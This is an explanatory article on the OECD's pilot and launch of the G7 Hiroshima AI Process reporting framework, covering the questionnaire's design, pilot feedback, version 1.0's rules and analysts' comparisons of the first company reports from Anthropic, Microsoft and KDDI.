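# The OECD pilot of the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework and the company reports that followed

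## The G7 code of conduct and the draft questionnaire, May 2023 to July 2024

The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework is a public questionnaire for organisations that develop or deploy advanced artificial intelligence. Organisations answer it voluntarily, covering topics such as how they test their systems, handle incidents and secure their models, and the OECD publishes each organisation's answers as a report. The questions are based on a code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in October 2023. The OECD piloted a draft with 20 organisations in ten countries between July and September 2024, before the framework opened to the public in February 2025.

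The Group of Seven (G7) is a forum of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which the European Union also takes part. Its presidency rotates among the seven countries each year, and it has no permanent staff. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body in Paris. Its permanent staff, the OECD Secretariat, compares national policies and drafts non-binding standards.

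The G7's statements from these years give no explicit reason for choosing the OECD to monitor the code, but the OECD's experience and existing ties to the G7 probably explain the choice. The OECD had worked on AI policy since 2016, and the G7 based the code on the principles in the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI. *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers’ Meeting* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also lists the OECD as one of two invited organisations. The other was the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative on responsible AI.

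### The code and its 11 actions

The Hiroshima AI Process began at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. RTÉ, in *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI*, reported that the leaders would set up a working group on generative AI to cover issues from copyright to disinformation. In July and August, the OECD compiled a report on the risks and opportunities that G7 members thought most pressing. After receiving the report, the G7 digital ministers issued a statement on 7 September 2023 that called a code for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" and listed ten principles it might contain.

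The final code keeps all ten of the ministers' principles in some form, but it extends the first from safety measures before deployment to measures across a system's whole life. The code also adds an eleventh item on data and intellectual property, both of which the ministers had said in September they were still considering.

The leaders endorsed the result in the G7 statement of 30 October 2023. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Code of Conduct from here on) provides "voluntary guidance" for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems". The phrase takes in generative AI and the most advanced foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many uses. The G7 set no threshold of computing power or capability, so each organisation judges for itself whether the code applies to it. Universities,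 charities and public bodies may endorse it as well as companies. In plain words, the 11 actions are:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using both internal and independent external tests.
2. After release, watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and deal with them.
3. Publish each system's capabilities and limits, and its appropriate and inappropriate uses.
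4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Adopt and disclose policies on AI governance, risk management and privacy.
6. Protect models, data and premises against intruders and insiders.
7. Where technically feasible, give users a way to recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks.
8. Give priority to research and investment that reduce societal, safety and security risks.
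9. Give priority to AI that addresses the world's greatest problems, such as climate, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The first action, by far the longest, lists seven kinds of risk for developers to test for: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; dangers to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure; models that copy themselves or train other models; bias, discrimination and breaches of law; threats to democracy and human rights; and chain reactions that could harm a whole city or community. The preamble also states that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or "pose substantial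 risks to safety, security and human rights".

Elsewhere the code repeatedly uses phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where feasible", and many sentences only encourage action. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) describes the code as one of many guidelines meant to turn general principles into practice, many of which are soft law, meaning they are not legally binding. A company that ignored the code would face no penalty under it.

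Inflection, an American AI start-up, declared its support for the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, alongside the G7 governments and "a group of leading AI companies". Neither Inflection nor the other companies had to report on their tests or security afterwards. In the G7 ministers' statement of 1 December 2023, the governments welcomed these endorsements and planned a website listing the organisations that commit to the code, but the list would not describe what those organisations did.

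Actions 3 and 5 of the code call for publication, and a developer who took them seriously would have disclosed a good deal. But the G7 set no common format, date or recipient, so one company's safety paper and another's blog post could both count. The governments evidently saw the problem, because they promised in the code to propose "monitoring tools and mechanisms" after consulting the OECD and others.

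### From Trento to Apulia

The ministers repeated that promise in their December work plan, and Italy took it over with the G7 presidency in 2024. On 15 March the digital ministers, meeting in Verona and Trento, issued the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), usually known as the Trento Declaration. They promised to develop ways of monitoring how organisations apply the code, with the OECD's support. An annex gives two purposes, to foster accountability and to "understand the impact and effectiveness of the Code of Conduct". The second is much harder to achieve, because a company can describe its practices on a form, but finding out whether the code affected them also requires knowing what the company would have done without it.

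Meanwhile, government support grew quickly. On 2 May 2024 Japan's prime minister, Kishida Fumio, announced a Friends Group of 49 countries and regions that back the process (Habuka and Socol de la Osa). By March 2026 the group had 66 members, and a Partners Community had 38 companies and international organisations (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). These are also declarations of support, and they did not show what developers were doing.

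The G7 leaders took up the monitoring tool, by then called a "reporting framework", at their summit in Apulia, Italy, in June 2024. In their communiqué, published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, they welcomed its development and looked forward to its pilot ahead of the ministers' meeting in October. They also promised to work towards "a brand" for organisations that voluntarily take part. The brand would show that a company had joined the reporting scheme, but the leaders attached no performance standard to it.

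Several hands shaped the questions. According to the Italian presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7's Digital and Tech Working Group oversaw the drafting, the OECD supported it and presented the first draft, and experts from business, academia, civil society and research institutes contributed over some months. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* names the 17 organisations on the task force that informed the work:

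- Fourteen are companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, NEC, NTT, OpenAI and OpenText. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, but the OECD counts it separately.
- Three are not: the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), France's national metrology and testing laboratory (LNE), and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk.

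So most of the group that advised on the questions were firms that would later be asked to answer them. There is a good case for this in a voluntary scheme, because developers know which questions they can answer and will ignore a form they find unworkable. But they also have an interest in being asked comfortable questions. Neither the overview nor the OECD's list records who proposed what, so neither shows how far that interest shaped the draft.

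### What the draft asked

The OECD's draft questionnaire, *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), gives its purpose as "to contribute to monitoring the voluntary application of the Code of Conduct". When it announced the pilot, the OECD also promised that the framework would allow "transparency and comparability" of what organisations do to reduce risks, and would help good practices to spread. Comparability is a demanding aim because readers must be able to see real differences in practice when they compare two organisations' answers.

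The OECD divided the form into 17 sections, lettered A to Q. Section A asks for the respondent's name, organisation and email address. Sections B to O follow the code action by action. Sections B to D contain the questions on Action 1, which cover identifying, evaluating and managing risk, and Section E only collects documents and feedback on that action. Every section from B to O except E opens with the relevant passage of the code, so the full passage on Action 1 appears three times. Section P leaves space for anything else, such as work under other voluntary schemes, and Section Q invites comments on the form.

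The questionnaire has 53 questions, counting only those the OECD numbered within each action. Of these, 25 are yes-or-no, two are multiple-choice and 26 are open-ended.

| Action | Subject | Questions | Yes/no | Multiple-choice | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identifying, evaluating and managing risk | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | Monitoring after deployment | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Transparency reports | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
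| 4 | Sharing information on incidents | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Governance policies | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | Security | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | Marking AI-generated content | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | Safety research and investment | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | Global challenges | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Technical standards | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | Data, privacy and intellectual property | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 53 | 25 | 2 | 26 |

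The form takes more work than that count suggests. Every yes/no question has a follow-up box, and the multiple-choice question on testing has four, covering red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), outside tests, the metrics used and their limitations. Each action also has a box for links to public documents and another for feedback on the questions. The form has 110 fields in total, and respondents had to submit it in a single session.

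Readers could compare companies' answers to some of the questions, if the companies answered plainly. For example, the OECD asked how often an organisation reviews its security measures, at which points in a system's life it runs evaluations, and which international standards it has adopted.

Many of the other questions are looser. The second question under Action 1 asks how an organisation would "define and/or classify different types of risks", with "unreasonable risks" as the example. The G7 code uses that term without defining it, and the OECD left the definition to respondents. This is defensible, since a company's own definition is informative. But if companies classify risks differently, their answers to the later questions about managing "identified risks" will refer to different things. The first question is also loose, because it covers all seven kinds of risk from Action 1 at once.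 A company could fill in the box by writing at length about bias without mentioning biological weapons.

Other questions, such as "Does your organization's testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?", invite only the answer "Yes", so the explanation is what matters. The OECD put an asterisk, the usual sign of a compulsory field, beside all 53 numbered questions, but beside the follow-up box for only five of the 25 yes/no questions. If the asterisks had their usual meaning, a respondent could have answered "Yes" to the other 20 without explaining any of those answers.

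The form also repeats itself, partly because the code does. The last question under Action 1 is whether the organisation pursues "research and investment related to any of the following", with a list that includes safety, security, bias and transparency. The OECD also asked, under Action 8, about taking part in "projects, collaborations and investments in research" that support safety, security and trustworthiness. A company with one research programme would have to describe it twice. Action 1 also has an open question about the steps a company takes to "address risks and vulnerabilities", and Action 2 has a yes/no question about much the same thing.

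The draft is long but leaves out parts of the code. No question covers the provision in Action 1 that developers should be able to trace the data and decisions behind a system. The draft also doesn't address the near-prohibition in the preamble, for instance by asking whether the organisation had ever withheld a system because it considered it too dangerous. In Action 8, the G7 listed environmental and climate impacts among the risks to manage, but the matching question concerns research to "maximize socio-economic and environmental benefits from AI". The questions refer throughout to "advanced AI systems", but the draft has no field for naming the systems that the answers describe.

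The OECD told respondents to leave out confidential and proprietary information, and said it would use the pilot answers only to improve the form. In July 2024 it was still undecided whether later answers should be public, and the form's final question asked participants for their views. According to its own announcement, the OECD put the survey online on 19 July, but the Italian presidency's overview gives the date as 9 July. Organisations had until 6 September to reply.

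## The pilot of summer 2024 and the framework launched in February 2025

The pilot ran from 19 July to 6 September 2024. (The *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* gives the start date as 9 July, probably by mistake, since the G7 ministers gave 19 July in a statement issued the day the overview came out.) The OECD put the draft questionnaire on its AI policy website and invited any organisation that develops advanced AI systems to fill it in, so the participants selected themselves.

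Twenty organisations from ten countries responded to the pilot. Five of the countries are G7 members (the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Canada), and the other five are Switzerland, Spain, Israel, Denmark and the Netherlands. The absence of France and Italy, the remaining G7 members, is odd because Italy held the G7 presidency and five of the 17 organisations on the task force are French or Italian: Mistral AI, LNE, SaferAI, iGenius and Leonardo. Unless the OECD counted them under other countries, none of these five tested the form they had advised on.

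The OECD Secretariat's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) is the fullest account of the pilot. The participants ranged from large technology companies to start-ups, and also included research institutes, academic institutions and consulting firms that work on AI compliance and auditing. The Secretariat did not say how many of each kind took part. It kept all the answers confidential, as the OECD had promised in its invitation, so that participants could be candid without exposing sensitive information.

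The OECD didn't publish a list of participants either. When it launched the framework, the OECD (2025) said "some of the world's largest developers" were "instrumental" in the pilot, but didn't name them. The task force list doesn't show who took part, since advising on a form and testing it are different jobs. At least one person, André Meyer-Vitali, a researcher at the German institute DFKI, has described doing both. In CERTAIN's *OECD presents reporting tool for advanced AI applications in Paris* (2025), he said he had enjoyed taking part in the framework's "development, testing and now the official launch". DFKI was therefore probably one of the 20, though he may have meant an earlier, informal test.

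### What the participants said

The Secretariat reported three strengths. Participants found that the draft covered AI governance comprehensively, that it matched the Code of Conduct, and that it could become an international mechanism for AI reporting. The match is unsurprising in a form that followed the code action by action and reprinted its text. The Secretariat attached no numbers to the praise, only words such as "several", but it did count the requests for changes:

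- Fourteen organisations wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions and so save them time.
- Thirteen wanted more flexible formatting, such as bullet points and hyperlinks.
- Twelve wanted clearer instructions, with word limits and examples.
- Nine wanted explanations of ambiguous terms, such as "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents".
- Six wanted the form to fit better with other voluntary schemes, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the White House's voluntary commitments.
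- Six wanted to know how the OECD would use and share their answers. Four of them worried about the disclosure of confidential or commercially sensitive information.

Participants also asked for a choice of disclosure levels, such as full publication or publication only in aggregate results. The OECD mentioned this request in its summary but did not say how many participants made it.

The 20 respondents were self-selected, so the counts can show that a problem existed but not how common a view was among AI developers generally. Fourteen complaints about repetition are good evidence of repetition, which anyone can confirm by reading the draft, but the difference between 14 and 12 means very little. The counts are also minimums, because participants commented in free-text boxes and the OECD didn't ask each of them about each point. The 11 organisations that didn't raise undefined terms may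 have found the terms clear or may have written about something else. Without a breakdown by type of organisation, nobody outside the OECD can tell whether the nine that did raise them were model developers or consultants.

The OECD also steered the comments somewhat by inviting feedback, under each action, on the clarity of the questions, the ease of answering, the time needed and the amount of internal consultation. Accordingly, most of the counted requests are about the work of filling in the form. None is for harder questions or for someone to check the answers, and organisations that expected to report later had little reason to ask for either. Readers of the future reports might have asked, but few were among the respondents. The G7 ministers said civil society was engaged in the pilot, but the Secretariat's description of the respondents includes no civil society groups.

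### From Cernobbio to Paris

The OECD presented the results to G7 members on 18 September, 12 days after the survey closed. The digital ministers discussed them at Cernobbio, on Lake Como, on 15 October. In their joint statement, the G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024), the ministers thanked the participants, said they aimed to "advance" the framework by the end of the year, and looked forward to a brand for organisations that take part.

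The Italian presidency published its overview the same day. The overview listed four tasks for the rest of 2024: mapping existing AI reporting frameworks to avoid duplication, shortening the text based on that map, designing an online interface, and proposing the brand. It left out the participants' criticisms, which became public only on 19 December, when the OECD posted the Secretariat's report. The G7 was still revising the questionnaire at that point. The OECD had planned to launch it in the last quarter of 2024, but Italy's presidency ended before the launch.

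The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025 at its headquarters in Paris. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025), this was three days before the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in the same city. Thirteen companies had already pledged to complete a report: seven Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and six American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). Meta and Mistral AI, which had both sat on the task force, had not pledged. The OECD asked for the first reports by 15 April 2025 and accepted later ones on a rolling basis.

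### Version 1.0 and its rules

Version 1.0 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* groups its questions by subject, whereas the draft followed the code's 11 actions one at a time.

| Section | Actions of the code | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 |
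| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | 2 |
| 6. Research and investment in AI safety | 1, 7, 8 | 4 |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 9 | 4 |
| Total | | 39 |

The OECD marked only one of the 39 questions as yes/no, the one asking whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. Nearly all the others are free text. The draft had 25 yes/no questions.

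Any organisation can take part if it is in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. The OECD sets no minimum for the organisation's size or for how advanced its systems are. The organisation must answer every question and attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the report in full. It may also ask for supporting information, which it doesn't publish, or for additional answers between reports.

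Before publication, the Secretariat checks that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions, and that any links work. It does not assess the substance of the answers. For example, it would not verify a company's claim that outside experts test all its models.

The names and logos of organisations that commit to the code and complete a report appear under the HAIP brand on the OECD's website. The brand's emblem combines a cherry blossom for Japan's presidency, an olive tree for Italy's and roots shaped like a neural network (OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). The brand shows only that an organisation participates, as the leaders had implied in Apulia. The OECD states that a listing does not endorse an organisation's practices or certify that it complies with the code.

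The OECD can remove an organisation from its list if the organisation is found to be in an ineligible country, fails to report for over a year or ignores a request for additional answers. It may also remove an organisation for knowingly giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report, which is the closest the rules come to a sanction for false reporting. But since the Secretariat doesn't investigate the answers, the evidence would probably have to come from a journalist, a researcher or a former employee, and the rules include no procedure for weighing it.

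### What became of the requests

The OECD partly met the most common request, which was to reduce repetition. It cut the numbered questions from 53 to 39 and removed the form's long extracts from the code. It also reduced the form from 110 fields to 39 answer boxes, although some of the 110 were only for feedback on the pilot.

Much of the reduction, however, comes from putting several questions in one box. A single question in the first section covers risk metrics and their caveats, access to channels for reporting vulnerabilities, and rewards for reporting them. Another, on information security, has five numbered parts. The 39 questions contain 56 separate ones, not counting follow-ups such as "If so, how?" That is slightly more than the draft's 53, though the draft had a few extra questions in its follow-up boxes.

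Some of the duplicates also survived. In the draft, the OECD had asked about safety research under both Action 1 and Action 8. In version 1.0 both questions are in Section 6, two places apart and nearly identical. Section 2 has three questions about how the organisation addresses risks or vulnerabilities. The OECD also added an overlap in Section 4, where it asks how the organisation shares information about incidents and, in the next question, whether it does so. Drawing on interviews with 11 companies that had completed version 1.0, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) still called the questions "too long and repetitive" in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, presented in June 2025.

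The cuts also made the form less specific about risk. The draft's first question referred to the seven kinds of risk in Action 1, which were listed in full above it. Version 1.0 omits both the reference and the list, and its corresponding question gives "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse" as examples. Biological weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves don't appear anywhere in the new form. A company can now answer all 39 questions in good faith without mentioning the gravest risks in the code, though a careful developer will bring them up anyway.

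The OECD also dropped some of the questions whose answers were easiest to compare. It removed the question about when in a system's life an organisation runs evaluations. The framework's questions cover the use of technical standards in three places, but organisations are no longer asked which ones they have adopted. The OECD kept the question about how often an organisation reviews its security measures. The claim in the launch announcement that companies could now provide "comparable information" therefore rests mainly on their answering under the same headings.

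The revision did fill two gaps. Organisations now have to say whether they disclose the sources of their training data. They also have to say what research they pursue to reduce the environmental and socio-economic risks of AI, whereas the draft had covered only research into its benefits.

The OECD appears to have met at least half of this formatting request. The draft had a separate box for links under each action. Version 1.0 has no such boxes, and companies put links in their answers. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) found that a third of the reports they studied used links extensively. The OECD's instructions don't mention bullet points.

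**Instructions.** Twelve participants had asked for word limits and examples, and version 1.0 has neither. Section 7 says "Please provide examples", but this asks companies for examples of their own work. The OECD did add an estimate that the form takes three to four hours, depending on how readily the information is available. That is about five or six minutes a question, which suggests the OECD expected short answers drawn from existing documents. If so, it would have helped to tell companies this. In a working paper of July 2025, Ema and colleagues reported that companies were unsure how much detail to give, and that some suggested a word or page limit, as participants in the pilot had a year earlier.

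The clearest unmet request was for a definition of "unreasonable risks". The G7 had left the term undefined in the code, and the OECD's draft had left the definition to each organisation. Nine participants asked for explanations of ambiguous terms, and the Secretariat named this one among them. Version 1.0 still leaves the definition to each organisation, and its first question is how the organisation defines or classifies "different types of risks related to AI, such as unreasonable risks".

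Two developers might test similar models and find that each would slightly help someone trying to make a pathogen. The first treats any contribution to mass casualties as unreasonable, so it holds its model back until it has added safeguards. The second weighs expected harm against expected benefit, decides that the risk is reasonable, and releases its model as it is. Both can truthfully report that they release no systems with unreasonable risks. Readers of those statements will see the difference only if both companies also explain in detail how they define unreasonable risk.

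The OECD had some reason to leave the definition open. A common definition would have required the G7 governments to agree on how much risk is acceptable, which they had avoided doing in the code itself, and a single threshold might not suit both a telephone company's chatbot and a frontier model. But the OECD could have asked for the parts of a definition, such as how severe and how likely a harm must be and who in the company decides, instead of asking a question that a company can answer completely with one vague sentence.

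The term "advanced AI systems" is no clearer. According to Bogen and colleagues, the OECD defines these as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, which would include a spam filter. Business at OECD, which represents business at the organisation, says in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) that the framework is aimed specifically at developers of "the most advanced AI systems". The two descriptions cover very different groups of companies. Some of Ema and colleagues' interviewees liked the vagueness because it made room for newer technology such as small language models and AI agents. Version 1.0 also refers to "incidents" rather than "significant incidents", and each company decides what counts as one.

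Some pilot participants raised the overlap with other voluntary schemes, which was a real burden. According to *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), nine companies had signed both the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the commitments that the White House secured in 2023. If one of them also reported to the OECD, it might describe the same safety tests three times. In its blog post about the launch, *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025), the OECD presented alignment with "multiple risk management systems" as a key strength that reduces duplicate reporting.

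That alignment is hard to find in the questionnaire. Each section lists the relevant actions of the G7 code, but the OECD doesn't name any other scheme or show which questions a company has already answered elsewhere. It also removed the draft's Section P, where organisations could describe their work under related initiatives. Lawyers at Covington, writing in Inside Global Tech (2025), pointed out that the code shares themes with binding laws such as the EU's AI Act, but work on the same theme under another scheme doesn't count as an answer. In practice, a company mainly saves work by linking to documents it wrote for another scheme.

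The OECD clearly answered half of the request about the use of the answers. Under its rules, it will publish reports in full, and it tells organisations to leave out confidential and proprietary information. This addresses the fear that four participants had expressed, but the reports will lack whatever organisations leave out. It is less clear how others will use the reports. The companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed were unsure whether they were writing for governments, clients or the public, and some worried that outsiders would use the reports to rank them.

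The OECD turned down the request for different levels of disclosure. Every organisation has to answer every question, and the OECD publishes all the answers under the organisation's name, so none can appear only in aggregate results. This was probably the right decision, because readers can't compare companies from combined figures, and organisations could have used the brand without anyone outside the OECD seeing their answers. But companies still control how much they disclose, because the Secretariat accepts any answer that fills the box. A company that would have preferred to report in confidence can submit a short, general report, which will pass the same checks as a detailed one.

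## The first public reports and what analysts found in them, 2025 to January 2026

Nineteen organisations reported between February and April 2025. By the OECD's dates, the first was MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, on 15 February. The last was the Japanese internet company Rakuten on 23 April, eight days after the deadline. Thirteen companies had pledged at the launch to report, and only Amazon had not yet reported. The other seven organisations that reported included TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

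### Who reported

Published totals for 2025 range from 19 to 25, mostly because people counted at different times.

| Dates in 2025 | New reports | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February to 23 April | The first 19 | 19 |
| 28 May | TELUS Digital | 20 |
| 15 October to 18 November | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA | 24 |
| 29 December | Infosys | 25 |

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, which announced the first reports, gives the lowest total and lists Rakuten twice. The OECD's own analysis, published in September, covers 20 reports. The January 2026 study by Bogen and colleagues covers the 24 available by late November. They worked with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit.

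Two of the OECD's statements don't fit this sequence. The OECD dated all 20 reports to April in a summary of its analysis, but TELUS Digital's report came out at the end of May. It also wrote on its page about the revised framework that its 2025 paper had analysed 25 reports, but five of those came out after the paper.

Of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues studied, nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. Infosys, an IT company, later filed a report from India. No organisation in France, Italy or the United Kingdom, three of the seven G7 countries, filed a report in 2025. Nor did any in Switzerland, Spain or the Netherlands. The United Kingdom and these last three countries all had participants in the pilot, so at least four of the 20 pilot participants published no report that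 year, unless they filed through an office in another country.

Eighteen of the 24 organisations had 250 employees or more, three were medium-sized and three had fewer than ten. Bogen and colleagues list the reports' page counts in their annex, from 9 for the German consultancy Data Privacy and AI to 60 for Microsoft. Half the reports have 17 pages or fewer, including the text of the questions. None of the nine Japanese reports is longer than 18 pages, while five of the six large American companies wrote at least 23. Length is a poor guide to content, though. TELUS Digital filed the second-longest report, at 43 pages, but marked several sections "not applicable" because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems.

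### Three answers to the first question

The first question in version 1.0 is about how an organisation classifies risks. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, answered it with one sentence directing readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its website. In that section, part of its *Transparency Hub*, the company says it looks for a wide spectrum of risks and deals with catastrophic ones under its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it adds safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of capability. Anthropic had therefore published at least part of a classification, but it included none of it in the answer. Of its 39 answers, 33 do little more than direct readers to its other pages, which explains why the report is only ten pages long.

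Microsoft's answer to the same question, in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), runs to several hundred words. It opens with general remarks about AI governance, one paragraph of which appears twice. It then lists three dangerous capabilities that Microsoft tracks in its most capable models: significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; significant help with highly disruptive cyberattacks; and the ability to do expert-level work, including AI research, without supervision. Microsoft may deploy a model that it rates as low or medium risk on these, with appropriate safeguards. A model rated high or critical needs further review and mitigation first, and if Microsoft can't reduce a risk enough, it says it will pause development and deployment.

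Microsoft also sorts the uses of AI systems. "Restricted" uses are subject to specific limits. "Sensitive" uses, which could seriously affect people's lives or rights, go to a central office. "Unsupported" uses are those Microsoft didn't design or test the system for.

The Japanese telecoms company KDDI (2025) answers in a short paragraph with links. It classifies risks case by case, according to how it will use the AI, and takes account of Japan's business guidelines, the EU's AI Act and a risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency. It doesn't list any categories or explain which of the three documents takes priority if they differ. In its next answer, KDDI adds that staff use a checklist of concrete risks when they plan a system, but it gives no examples.

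None of the three companies uses the question's term, "unreasonable risks", in its answer. Microsoft comes closest to defining it, because its promise to pause implies that some risks are unacceptable. But its answer doesn't explain how the company decides that help with a weapon is "significant". A reader who had only the three answers would conclude that Microsoft classifies risks carefully, and would wrongly conclude that Anthropic hardly classifies them at all. The reader could discover that mistake only by consulting sources outside the report.

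Narrower questions produced answers that were much easier to compare. KDDI says it has no programme to reward people who report vulnerabilities, while Microsoft says its rewards for finding bugs extend to AI products. KDDI also reports that it reviews security measures at least once a year. Anthropic was asked the same question as part of a five-part question, and answered all five parts by referring to its website. Precise questions therefore make reports easier to compare only if companies have to answer them on the form.

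### What the OECD found

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, which summarises the first 20 reports by theme and calls its results "preliminary insights". The OECD does not verify the reports, so a finding that a practice is common means only that many organisations report it.

The OECD found that organisations evaluate risk by combining numerical measures with expert judgement, and that many use red-teaming and AI-assisted tools. Larger technology firms had more advanced methods and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole, while others concentrated on particular applications. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of ten findings, developers of highly capable models have adopted capability thresholds. These are levels of ability, such as being able to give real help to someone building a weapon, at which a company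 commits to adding safeguards. Microsoft's ratings work this way. Several developers therefore share the same basic method, though not necessarily the same levels.

The OECD found less progress on provenance tools, which help people establish where content came from. Most organisations tell users about AI through their policies or product design. In a press release, the OECD (2025) said that the use of watermarks, cryptographic signatures and content credentials (information attached to a file about its origin) remained limited beyond some large firms. The individual reports support this finding. Microsoft says every image made with its Bing Image Creator carries content credentials, while KDDI was researching watermarks for images and had not put any provenance tool into operation. The limited use of these tools is probably the most reliable of the OECD's main findings, since companies have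 little reason to understate their use of a tool that the code encourages.

On incidents, the OECD reported more response plans, more collaboration within the industry and "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures". The last is harder to confirm. When asked whether they report incident information publicly, KDDI referred to its exchanges with public institutions and industry associations, and Anthropic linked to its website and mentioned an agreement to share information within the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Neither company said in its answer whether the public would hear about an incident.

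Several of the OECD's findings also describe change, such as "growing" investment in safety and "expanding" governance efforts, but the OECD had only one round of reports and no earlier answers to compare them with. Some companies may well have described increases, but the findings would then depend on their word. The summary generally uses terms such as "many" and "a small number" instead of counts, so readers can't tell whether 11 or 19 respondents followed a practice described as widespread.

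Firms that sell to consumers tend to publish documents about their models, while firms that sell to other businesses disclose most information in contracts. Organisations often work with governments and universities, but less often with civil society. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, Hersey (2025) pointed to the influence of EU legislation on how the companies govern AI. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of firms outside the EU to follow its rules anyway, and KDDI's reference to the AI Act is a small example. Hersey also noted that the reports vary widely and attributed this partly to the unstructured form.

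### Comparing and checking the reports

Bogen and colleagues looked more closely at that variation. They read the 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed people who had helped design the framework, members of civil society groups, and staff at major developers and deployers. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group, so the survey can't show what people in AI generally think. About half the respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. Since these respondents came from specialist channels, that suggests few people outside the field had heard of it.

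Their findings about the reports themselves are stronger because anyone can check them. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight wrote as developers and six as deployers, and the rest took a mixed or different approach. If one company writes that it "red-teams models before release" as a general policy and another describes the tests it ran on a single model, a reader can't tell which company is more careful, because the first may test everything lightly and the second may test only its flagship.

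The companies chose different scopes because they were unsure what the OECD wanted, not because they were being evasive. Ema and colleagues found that the people who wrote the reports didn't know whether to describe specific models or company policy. Some, whose companies both develop and use AI, were unsure which role to write about. The OECD could fix most of this confusion with better instructions.

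Bogen and colleagues found that most answers, even relatively detailed ones, "remained high-level and difficult to verify". Most organisations didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described safety tests but rarely gave results, such as error rates, that would show whether the tests worked. Bogen and colleagues attribute this partly to questions that ask whether an organisation does something but not exactly what it does. For instance, companies wrote that they had policies on privacy but said little about how they remove personal details from training data.

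The study also found that some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have and relied on their own published documents. This is true of Anthropic's report but not of Microsoft's, which runs to 60 pages. Linking is defensible because the linked documents may contain far more than anyone would type into a form, and companies had complained about describing the same work repeatedly. But a company can rewrite a web page at any time. If Anthropic changed its Risk Identification section, its answer from April 2025 would effectively change too, and readers could no longer see what it had reported. Bogen and colleagues therefore advise companies to copy the relevant text into the form.

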